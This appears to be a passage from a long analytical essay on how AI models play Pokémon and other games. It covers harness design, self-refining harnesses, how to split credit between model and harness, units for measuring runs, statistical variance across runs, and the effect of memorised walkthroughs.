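In an appendix, Karten and colleagues describe a typical way of failing for each family of models:

- Claude models suffered "memory corruption cascades". Once a false statement had entered the context, they followed it for a long time.
- Gemini models went back and forth between contradictory goals.
- GPT models stuck to a poor plan for hours or days.
- Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got caught in calculation. In one battle, a Qwen model kept checking basic facts, such as whether water beats fire, while its time to choose a move ran out.

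The list is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it does not show that each model family has its own characteristic fault. The paper gives no counts, and the example for Qwen comes from a separate, battle-only track of the benchmark. The plans that last for days probably come from the streams, where each family had a different harness. The streams also contain many exceptions. Gemini's search for Tea and o3's imaginary Pokémon Center fit the list's description of Claude, while Claude Opus 4.5 stuck to its plans in the way the list attributes to GPT.

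To find out whether these patterns come from the models, someone would have to run all four model families in one harness and have people label the failures without knowing which model was playing. The organisers' five-model test already provides some of the records needed.

### A model that rewrites its harness during play

*Continual Harness* starts from a different question. On the Gemini stream, first Zhang and later Gemini itself had revised the harness. The new experiments compared three versions of a harness to see how much of this work a model can do alone:

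- The minimal harness gives the model the game and its buttons, with no tools or advice prepared for Pokémon.
- The self-refined harness starts from the minimal one, and the model changes it during the run.
- The expert harness contains the tools and specialised instances that the developers had built by hand.

Even the minimal harness includes a text map, which Claude never had on Hershey's stream. The experiments therefore measure what a model can add once it knows the layout around it. A comparison that started from screenshots alone might give quite different results.

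In a later post that applies the method to other games, Karten and colleagues describe the refining loop in detail. Four parts of the harness are open to change, namely the standing instructions, the notes, a set of reusable programs called skills, and the specialised instances. The loop works like this:

1. The model plays as usual. At each step it sees the current state of the game, recent events and an overview of its notes, skills and specialised instances. It can act, run a skill or edit any of these itself.
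2. After a fixed number of steps, the harness calls a second instance, the Refiner, and gives it the raw record of recent play.
3. The Refiner looks for what failed and what the record reveals about the game. It then rewrites any of the four parts.
4. The game continues from exactly where it was, with the revised harness.

Suppose the character has spent 100 steps walking into a ledge. The Refiner might add a note that ledges can only be crossed downwards, and a skill that finds a route around them. The Refiner resembles the critic in Zhang's harness, but a critic only gives advice, which the player model can ignore or forget. The Refiner's additions change what the main model sees and can do at every later step.

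The model can't restart the game. This is realistic, because many long tasks can't be restarted, but it means the loop can't test an edit by playing the same stretch with and without it. A mistaken edit stays in place until the model or the Refiner detects it.

The team ran this on Pokémon Red and Emerald with three models from Google's Gemini 3 family, listed here from largest to smallest: Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. They repeated the runs with different random seeds, which vary the chance events, and counted button presses, rather than steps, to reach each milestone.

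Pro clearly needed fewer button presses with the self-refined harness than with the minimal one, and refining the harness closed most of the gap to the expert harness. With Flash, the benefit varied a lot from run to run. Flash-Lite did worse with the self-refined harness than with the minimal one.

Upaa (2026), one of Karten's co-authors, tested the strong model for longer in a Princeton thesis, *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald*, running Gemini 3.1 Pro for 24 hours in each of five harness configurations. Harnesses the model developed itself matched or beat the expert harness over about the first 80% of the benchmark. Starting a new run with a harness from an earlier run sped up the opening by up to 20%, but if the model could not keep editing that harness, it did worse when the game got harder.

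This last result suggests that a harness fits both a particular model and a particular part of a game. Zhang's fixed harness in Gemini's second Blue run did not have this problem, but he had developed it over an entire playthrough of the same game.

### Why success has no fixed shares

The results with the three Gemini models show why it is often impossible to say what percentage of a result comes from the model and what percentage from the harness. In a simpler example with invented numbers, two models each play 100 times in each of two harnesses. The table gives the number of runs in which the model earns the first badge.

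| | Thin harness | Rich harness | Gain from the rich harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Strong model | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Gain from the strong model | 20 | 60 | |

The strong model in the rich harness wins 70 more runs than the weak model in the thin one. Upgrading the harness first adds 10 wins, and upgrading the model then adds 60. Upgrading the model first adds 20 wins, and upgrading the harness then adds 50. The harness therefore accounts for either one seventh or five sevenths of the improvement, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct.

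Statisticians call this an interaction. If the two improvements simply added up, the strong model in the rich harness would win 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 runs. It wins 80, and the extra 40 come from combining them.

Researchers can still divide up the variation in a table like this, but the result depends on a convention. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, gives a standard method. The average of all four cells is 35. The strong model's average is 20 above that, and the rich harness's is 15 above it, so the predicted number of wins for the strong model with the rich harness is 35 + 20 + 15 = 70. The actual number is 80, so the interaction in that cell is 10. The other three cells also differ from their predictions by 10.

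Squaring these effects gives 400 for the model, 225 for the harness and 100 for the interaction, or about 55%, 31% and 14% of the total. *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the harness's share, which brings that share to 45%. Counting it with the model instead would leave the harness with 31%.

The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are in the table. Adding a harness that makes every model fail would increase the harness's share without changing the other harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that on long tasks, changing the harness often shifts scores at least as much as changing the model. But it limits this claim to "comparable frontier models", and nearly equal models cannot account for much variation in scores.

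A harness feature can help one model and hurt another. Self-refinement also requires the model to diagnose its own failures and write tools that work. Pro did this well enough to benefit, but Flash-Lite probably filled its harness with bad notes and faulty tools, which then got in the way. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro had once spent 1,003 turns on a menu tool that it had never run.

A harness that takes work away from the model can have the opposite effect. In the battle track, Karten and colleagues measured each system by its expected chance of beating a random opponent. Gemma3-1B, a very small model, scored 29% by itself and 53% with a harness that searched several moves ahead. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% without that harness, so the search closed more than half of the gap between the two models. Calculating the interaction would also require Gemini's score with the search. Gemini could have gained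 at most 29 points, so the harness had less room to help it.

### Testing Karten's claim

Karten sums up this work by saying that acting over long stretches in a game world is a harness problem, not a model scale problem. He argues that coding agents work because of the prompts, memory and tools around the model, and that game-playing agents had lacked an equivalent.

Some of the evidence supports him. In early 2026, the same frontier models that made no real progress in Emerald without a harness reached the first badge with one. Deepest's older model beat a newer one. The team has also tested his idea on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for which a developer can't prepare tools based on a known map. Karten and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 25 public games in two harnesses. It scored 20.54% at a cost of $774 in their self-refining harness, and 8.25% at a cost of $5,674 in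 Hermes, a general harness that can also save skills.

Tool use helps explain the gap. In the self-refining harness, 62% of the model's actions came from saved skills. In Hermes, the model kept writing similar programs but almost never saved them. Only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) stored a skill or a note.

The reported difference in action counts, though, is partly an artefact of the runs' different limits. On the levels it completed, the model took 1.48 times as many actions as a person in the self-refining harness and 15.3 times as many in Hermes. But the self-refining run abandoned a game once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, while the Hermes run had a limit of 10,000 actions, so successes slower than that could raise only the Hermes average. The Hermes run completed more levels, 70 against 64. The different limits affect the scores less, because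 the benchmark rewards efficient play and very slow successes add little.

The same experiments contain the best evidence against Karten's claim. Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite are models of different sizes from one family, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of scale. Self-refinement helped Pro, the largest, but harmed Flash-Lite, the smallest. Karten himself concludes that refining a harness requires a useful model, and the ARC-AGI-3 post says the method "works best with strong frontier models". If the harness works only when the model is good enough, long-horizon play depends on the model as well as the harness.

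On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% once OpenAI kept its reasoning and summarised old messages. That is nearly twice the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro with its notes, skills and Refiner. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to measure the effects of the model and the harness exactly, but the results show that a stronger model in a simpler harness can beat a weaker one in a more elaborate harness.

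Karten's claim best describes early 2026, when frontier models knew a great deal about Pokémon and could reason well but could not make steady progress through a long game without support. Building a harness was therefore the quickest way to improve their results. The claim does not hold for Flash-Lite, where improvement required a better model or a harness that someone else had written. It also fits Fable 5 poorly, because that model finished a game without most of the support.

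### Can a weaker model improve its harness after all?

Flash-Lite's failure may have more to do with this particular loop than with small models in general. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also let three models rewrite their own harnesses, and tested them on three benchmarks of programming and computer tasks. Scores improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. On command-line tasks, the weakest model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, rose from 23.8% to 38.1% on problems whose records it had not seen when proposing changes.

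The two methods differ in how they treat a bad edit. Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory have the model propose several small changes, then rerun the tasks with each one. They keep a change only if it raises the score on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowers it on neither. A weak model can therefore make many bad suggestions without much harm. In Pokémon, the Refiner's edits took effect immediately, and the game could not return to an earlier state.

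This rule makes the uniform success less surprising. The filter uses both sets of tasks, including the one whose records the model never sees, so a final harness is unlikely to score worse than the first on either. The gains are probably too large to come only from selecting lucky runs, but a third set of tasks not used in the filter would give a less biased estimate.

Researchers could use this method in Pokémon with an emulator. The harness could save the game before each edit, play the next 200 steps with and without the edit, and keep the better version. If Flash-Lite improved under those conditions, its trouble in *Continual Harness* would come mainly from the lack of testing. This method would require playing every stretch at least twice, which the developers of a real-time agent usually can't do.

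### Crossed studies outside Pokémon

The largest differences in Pokémon come from comparing a rich harness with almost none, while researchers in other fields usually compare harnesses that are all fairly complete. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) ran eight models in four such harnesses on long office-style workflows in several languages. The harness mattered a great deal for some models and hardly at all for others.

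| Model | Best result | Worst result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.3% in Claude Code | 69.8% in Codex | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7% in Claude Code | 61.2% in Codex | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 79.3% in Claude Code | 66.6% in OpenClaw | 12.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Best in Hermes | | At most 0.9 |

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were each tested in both Codex and Claude Code, and the harness had a similar effect on both models. Going from Opus 4.7 in Codex to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code adds 31.1 points. The harness accounts for 18.5 or 22.5 of them, depending on which change comes first, and either figure is more than half of the gain. If GLM-5.1 replaced Opus 4.7, the harness's share would depend heavily on the order, because changing the harness barely affects GLM-5.1's score.

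The harness can also change which model wins. Opus 4.7 and the Qwen model were practically level in Claude Code, but in Codex Opus 4.7 scored 61.2%, at least 5.4 points behind the Qwen model, which scored 66.6% or higher in all four harnesses. A model doesn't always do best in its own maker's harness either. GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes, not in OpenAI's Codex.

Results from other tasks point to much smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three harnesses across seven models and found that no harness was consistently best. Four of the models attempted its larger set of tasks. Comparing each pair of harnesses on each of these models gives twelve differences, eight of which were within 5 points. Averaged over the models, the differences between harnesses were within 2 points. Averaging can hide cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another, but most of the individual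 differences were small too.

This is a fairly strong objection to extending Karten's claim to agents in general. Once harnesses provide competent tools and memory, the choice between them may matter less than the Pokémon experiments suggest. Pokémon is probably an extreme case because the models read its screen poorly and the game is so long.

It is less clear whether stronger models depend less on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. On a lenient measure of success, the stronger models' results tended to vary less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order. The pattern disappeared when only full credit counted, with a correlation of +0.16. One possible reason is that good models get most of a task done in any harness, but getting the last details right still depends on whether the harness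 helps them check their work.

*EdgeBench* (2026), whose tasks last 12 hours, comes closest to the length of a Pokémon run. It compared three ways to keep an agent working. The basic version continued a single session and restarted it if it stopped. The second had the model set itself a goal at the beginning and mark it complete only after checking the result. In the third, the harness repeatedly started a new session with an empty context window. The model had to read and update a progress file, and the harness added feedback from a judge to that file.

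Both of the more elaborate versions often beat the basic one, though the gains varied between tasks and models. The version with the progress file resembles Claude's harness, which replaces the conversation and leaves the notes in place. It often helped on 12-hour tasks, which suggests that written notes are useful well beyond Pokémon, even for models that can keep a single session going. But some of the gain may come from the judge's feedback, and a run with the progress file but no judge would show how much.

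## What progress in the game does and does not measure

Most of the controlled tests end at the first gym or use other tasks, so the streams are still the main evidence of how models handle a whole Pokémon game. People usually sum up a run by how far the model got and how long it took, but both figures are easy to misread, even when the harness stays the same.

### Where the models got stuck

In the worst stalls, the model usually failed at something narrower than long-run coherence, even though a stall of several weeks looks like a failure of coherence. A fairly simple aid would probably have got the model through.

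| Place | Episode | What failed | Aid that would probably have removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Moon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 78 hours | Route-finding, and memory of where it had been | Minimap of explored tiles |
| Erika's gym | Five Claude models in 2025, then Opus 4.5 for four days | Sight | Text label on trees that Cut removes |
| Silph Co. | Opus 4.5's two weeks | Sight, and a belief that items on the ground are worthless | Label naming the Card Key |
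| Cinnabar Mansion | Opus 4.5's month | Memory of which barriers went with which switch setting | Map that records the barriers for each setting |
| Victory Road | Opus 4.6's months | Planning, with some help from poor sight | Label on the floor switches, and a boulder agent like Zhang's |

The last column is partly guesswork, because none of these models had these aids at these places. The guesses for the gym and Victory Road have the most support, since Gemini had similar aids there and got through.

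Opus 4.5's time in Silph Co. shows how little a stall can reveal about coherence. The model kept looking for the way forward for about 50,000 steps. If the harness still summarised every 30 steps or so, the model kept that goal through more than 1,600 summaries. This was only half of what coherence requires, because its belief about items was useless, but a badge count doesn't reflect even that half.

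A model can also make progress without much coherence, because Pokémon keeps nearly everything the player has achieved. Badges are permanent, and most doors stay open once opened. If a confused model has a 10% chance each day of stumbling past an obstacle, its chance of getting past it within 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Hu makes the same point about Fable 5's wandering in *Team Rocket Edition*, and thinks that finishing the game that way would prove "patience, not intelligence".

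Twitch Plays Pokémon is an extreme example of finishing the game without much consistent planning. Thousands of people typing over one another finished Red in a little over 16 days, about as long as OpenAI's o3 took. The crowd did coordinate to some extent, and it pressed far more buttons than o3.

Leaving the Victory Road cave resets its boulders, so partial solutions don't accumulate there as they do elsewhere in the game. This may be one reason both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended their runs there. Victory Road is probably a better test of planning than the eight badges before it.

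Many failures that look like lost plans may also start with trouble carrying out basic actions. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) started models at saved moments in ten Game Boy games, including Red and Crystal, and gave them 500 short tasks, such as fishing for a Pokémon. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of them. The models often failed to walk up to an object or character and interact with it. A model that fails half of such tasks will wander and repeat itself in a long game, however good its notes are. The test covered smaller, cheaper models, so the figure doesn't describe a model like Fable 5.

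A more direct test of coherence would be to give the model an errand, have it fight several hundred training battles, and then check whether it still runs the errand. Battles require little vision or navigation if the harness reports health and moves as text, so a failure would be much easier to interpret.

### Steps, presses, hours and tokens

Which of two runs is longer can depend on the unit used to measure them. For example, if a developer lets a model queue more button presses in each step, the new run could take fewer steps than an earlier one but more button presses.

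| | Short sequences | Queued sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Button presses per step | 2 | 5 |
| Total button presses | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Seconds per step | 20 | 30 |
| Total hours | 56 | 42 |
| Output tokens per step | 300 | 700 |
| Total output tokens | 3.0 million | 3.5 million |

Queuing several button presses per step halves the number of steps and cuts the time by a quarter, but the model presses 25% more buttons and writes 17% more tokens. It makes the extra presses because it can't see the screen between queued ones. If a wall is two tiles away and the model has queued five presses of "up", three of them do nothing. With two presses per step, it would have seen the wall in the next screenshot. Judged by steps alone, the model would appear twice as efficient, although it was playing slightly worse.

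Something similar probably happened with Opus 4.7, whose longer sequences make its step count hard to compare with those of earlier Claude models. Sequence length also differs between models on the same harness. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu reports that Fable 5 sent an average of 3.3 presses per call. In earlier informal runs on the same harness, Opus 4.8 never sent more than three presses per call, and a small Qwen model sent a single press 60% of the time. All three models had the same tool with the same description.

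Step counts can't be reliably compared between streams. Karten and colleagues point out that the projects report "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions. In their own benchmark, they count one action each time the agent sends button presses to the emulator. A turn in which Claude only edits its notes would not count by that definition, though it counts as a step on the stream. One call to Gemini's pathfinding agent could also move the character 50 tiles, while Claude's navigator could not reach beyond the screen.

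Measuring a run in hours avoids these problems, but the total also depends on server speed, downtime and whether the game pauses while the model generates its response. In the competition that Karten and colleagues ran, the team Deepest came fifth by time but first by steps.

Token counts track the cost of a run more closely, but they don't measure how well a model plays either. In the battle track of the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 had expected win rates of 91% and 90% against a random opponent, but GPT-5.2 wrote about 4,270 output tokens per turn and Gemini wrote 54. A battle cost $1.25 with GPT-5.2 and less than 7 cents with Gemini.

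Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SpeedrunBench*, count game frames, the individual images that a Game Boy draws about 60 times a second. Frames measure how much game time the player uses, regardless of how the model bundles its presses or how long it thinks. Three models reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue from screenshots:

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Approximate game time |
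|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 2 hours 13 minutes |

All three models would score the same by badge count, as Fujinuma and colleagues note, but their frame counts differ by a factor of three. Frame counts also leave out thinking time, so a model could think for an hour before each button press without penalty.

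The best unit depends on the purpose. Frames or button presses are best for judging how directly a model plays, money for judging whether it is worth using, and hours for judging its use in urgent real-world tasks. Steps are useful mainly for comparing runs of one model in one unchanged harness, even though streams report them most often.

### How little one run can show

Nearly every result on the streams comes from a single run. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Bradshaw estimated that a sound test would need at least ten full playthroughs per model. A simple calculation with invented run times suggests that ten runs is about right for detecting large differences between models but too few for small ones.

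Suppose a model is equally likely to finish the game in 200, 300, 400, 500 or 600 hours. The longest run is three times the shortest, roughly the spread that Karten and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a much shorter route. If two copies of this model race once, 12 of the 25 equally likely pairs of times differ by at least 200 hours. So in 48% of races, one copy would win by more than a week, and viewers would probably conclude that it was the better model.

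Next, suppose a new model really is better and saves 100 hours on every run, so that it takes between 100 and 500 hours, an average improvement of 25%. If we compare one run from each model, the new model wins in 15 of the 25 possible pairs, ties in four and loses in six, so the worse model finishes first about a quarter of the time.

More runs help, but slowly. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires 16σ²/d² runs per model, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run and d is the difference to be detected. The standard deviation here is about 141 hours, so σ² is about 20,000. Detecting the 100-hour improvement takes 16 × 20,000 / 10,000 = 32 runs of each model. Detecting a 200-hour improvement, which would halve the average time, takes eight. Bradshaw's ten playthroughs could reliably identify a model that is twice as fast, but would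 often miss one that takes a quarter less time.

Coding-agent tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. They recommend repeated runs and a calculation like the one above to decide how many. Their scores average over hundreds of problems, which evens out much of the luck. A Pokémon run has far fewer independent tests, and one of them can make up much of the total. Cinnabar Mansion alone took more than half of the steps Opus 4.5 needed to get that far.

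Long tasks may also be unusually sensitive to early luck. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, found that scores varied most between runs on complex tasks involving several applications. It suggests that these tasks have more decision points, so a small early difference has more chances to grow. On one expense task, an Opus model and a Qwen model both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen could not reproduce it. The two models would look equal if only their best runs were reported. This matters for Fable 5's win in FireRed because Anthropic has not disclosed the number of attempts.

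Cost is the main reason nobody repeats full runs. *Research Notes* estimated $1,500 for getting through Mt. Moon in early 2025, so ten attempts at that one cave would have cost $15,000 per model. Time is less of an obstacle, because a developer with enough money could run ten emulators at once. Testers could save a lot of money by repeating only the hard parts from saved games.

A single completed run shows that a model can finish the game, at least in that harness. An unfinished run is weaker evidence that the model can't, especially when the developer ends it because a new model has come out, as Hershey did two weeks after Opus 4.5 entered Victory Road.

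### What the models already know

Pokémon Red is one of the most thoroughly documented games, and language models' training data includes walkthroughs of it. When Ashok and colleagues asked models how to progress through several Pokémon games, the models correctly gave nearly every step for Red and Crystal. GPT-5, for instance, identified where to buy the drink for the thirsty guards, which a child would have to discover by exploring.

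The best-known example on the streams is a small tree on the east side of Cerulean City, which the player has to cut down to reach the next part of the game. A follower of the Claude stream argues that Gemini got much further than Claude in 2025 simply because it had memorised that this tree was the way out. Two other explanations are that Zhang's harness labelled the tree and that Gemini had better vision. Gemini would cut the tree under any of these explanations. Someone could test for memory by editing the game so that the exit is on the west side, since a model relying on memory would keep going east.

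According to the same follower, later Claude models did know about the tree, as well as roughly where dungeons have their exits, where to get the hidden moves and which floor of Silph Co. holds the key. This complicates the Claude series, otherwise the cleanest comparison of models over time, because some of the progress from one model to the next may come from better recall of walkthroughs as well as better sight and reasoning. Recall seems to vary between models. Hu found that a small local Qwen model gave the three starting Pokémon of FireRed as Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko, which come from two later generations of games, whereas Fable 5 recognised a minor trainer on Route 3 from his opening line about shorts and tried to recall his team.

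Individual puzzles suffer less from this problem. Thousands of web pages give the floor a key is on in a short sentence that a model can use directly. But the solution to a boulder puzzle is usually a picture or a long list of moves, and the list works only from one starting position. To use it, the model has to track the character's exact tile and detect when a push has gone wrong, which is hard for models anyway. Opus 4.6 had learned the game's plot but apparently not what a floor switch in Victory Road looks like.

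This protection depends on the kind of puzzle. The shutters in Crystal's Goldenrod Underground open if the player flips the switches in the right order. That order is easy to write down, and Gemini 3 Pro usually gave it correctly when Zhang asked for it outside the run.

### Tests with less familiar games

Fan-made Pokémon games are the most direct way to keep a model from relying on a memorized walkthrough, because the controls and battles stay much the same while the story and map are new. Ashok and colleagues used two, Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, and found in a quiz that the models knew less than 30% of the steps needed to progress through either.

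They then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play both kinds of game in one harness, which built its own map and notes and did not read the game's memory. In Red, the model's goal on the first frame was to trigger a meeting with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 turns of the harness's loop, it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, collected a parcel in the next town and carried it back. Then its memory failed, and it kept trying to choose a first Pokémon again. In Brown, it spent its first 100 steps walking in and out of houses in the starting town, then got stuck repeating itself and never got a Pokémon. The same contrast appeared between Crystal and Prism.

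Brown's opening does not seem much harder than Red's. In both games, the player gets a Pokémon by walking out of the first town, since Brown's professor lives in the next town to the south. Memory, rather than the difficulty of the map, therefore probably explains most of the difference here. Ashok and colleagues go further, concluding that even frontier models cannot play through a game like Pokémon without specially built aids. Their tests don't support so broad a claim, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already finished FireRed from screenshots alone.

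Hu's comparison of FireRed with the fan-made *Team Rocket Edition* gives a better idea of what a strong model loses without a walkthrough. Fable 5 updated its notes 68 times in FireRed and 66 times in *Team Rocket Edition*, and the share of repeated screens was 8% in the first and 11% in the second. So the model was about as diligent in both games and did not simply freeze. But it noted 34 times that a character was repeating dialogue, up from six in FireRed, and Hu estimates that it covered about 1% of the main story instead of 10%. The percentages exaggerate the gap, which is roughly threefold when measured in human playing time, because *Team Rocket Edition* is a much longer game.

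Fujinuma and colleagues compared how ten models performed in Pokémon Blue and in Tuxemon, a lesser-known open-source game of the same type. They gave each model a recording of button inputs that reached the first gym and let it edit the recording 200 times to make it faster. The models' rankings in the two games were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.18. The researchers conclude that results on a popular game do not predict results on an unfamiliar one.

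The evidence for this is weak. With only ten models, a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.5. No model improved the Pokémon recording by more than 1%, so the ranking of the models on that game may be close to arbitrary. Editing a recording also doesn't require the model to look at the screen. The most telling result may be that every model produced at least one Pokémon recording faster than the original, while four of the ten never produced a Tuxemon recording that reached the gym.

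Others have used games that depend less on pixel art, such as Civilization V and the card game Slay the Spire. In one informal attempt at Slay the Spire, Claude lost to the boss at the end of the first act and sometimes confused the rules. These games test planning more directly because their choices are easy to put into text. But they are also well documented, so they reduce the effect of poor vision more than the effect of memorised knowledge.

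None of these games has drawn nearly as large an audience as the Pokémon streams. This is a loss for research, because much of what is known about how models fail in the long runs comes from viewers who watched for months and wrote down what they saw.

### Harnesses fitted to one family of models

Each well-documented harness was designed in response to the failures of one company's models. Hershey designed his navigator and notes system around Claude's mistakes, and Zhang designed his pathfinding agent around Gemini's. Even a prompt that seems general may contain advice that only one model family needs.

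Money reinforced this, because the developers had free tokens only for their own company's models. Zhang could try a dozen fixes for Gemini at no cost, but would have had to pay for every step Claude took in the same harness. Nobody has published full playthroughs with models from all three companies in one harness.

Such a test would be valuable, but it would favour the model the harness was developed for. If Claude did badly in Zhang's harness, the cause could be Claude itself or a year of small decisions that suited Gemini. o3's trouble with tool results in *Research Notes* is a mild example, because an observer who did not know about it would have blamed o3's reasoning.

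A fairer design would give every model the same amount of tuning. A developer could start each model family in the same bare harness, spend the same number of hours and tokens fixing its problems, then freeze the resulting harnesses and compare the models on a game nobody had used for tuning. This would measure how well each model does with a fixed amount of help, which is close to what a company choosing a model wants to know. It would also cost far more than any of the streams, since every family would need its own development run before the test.
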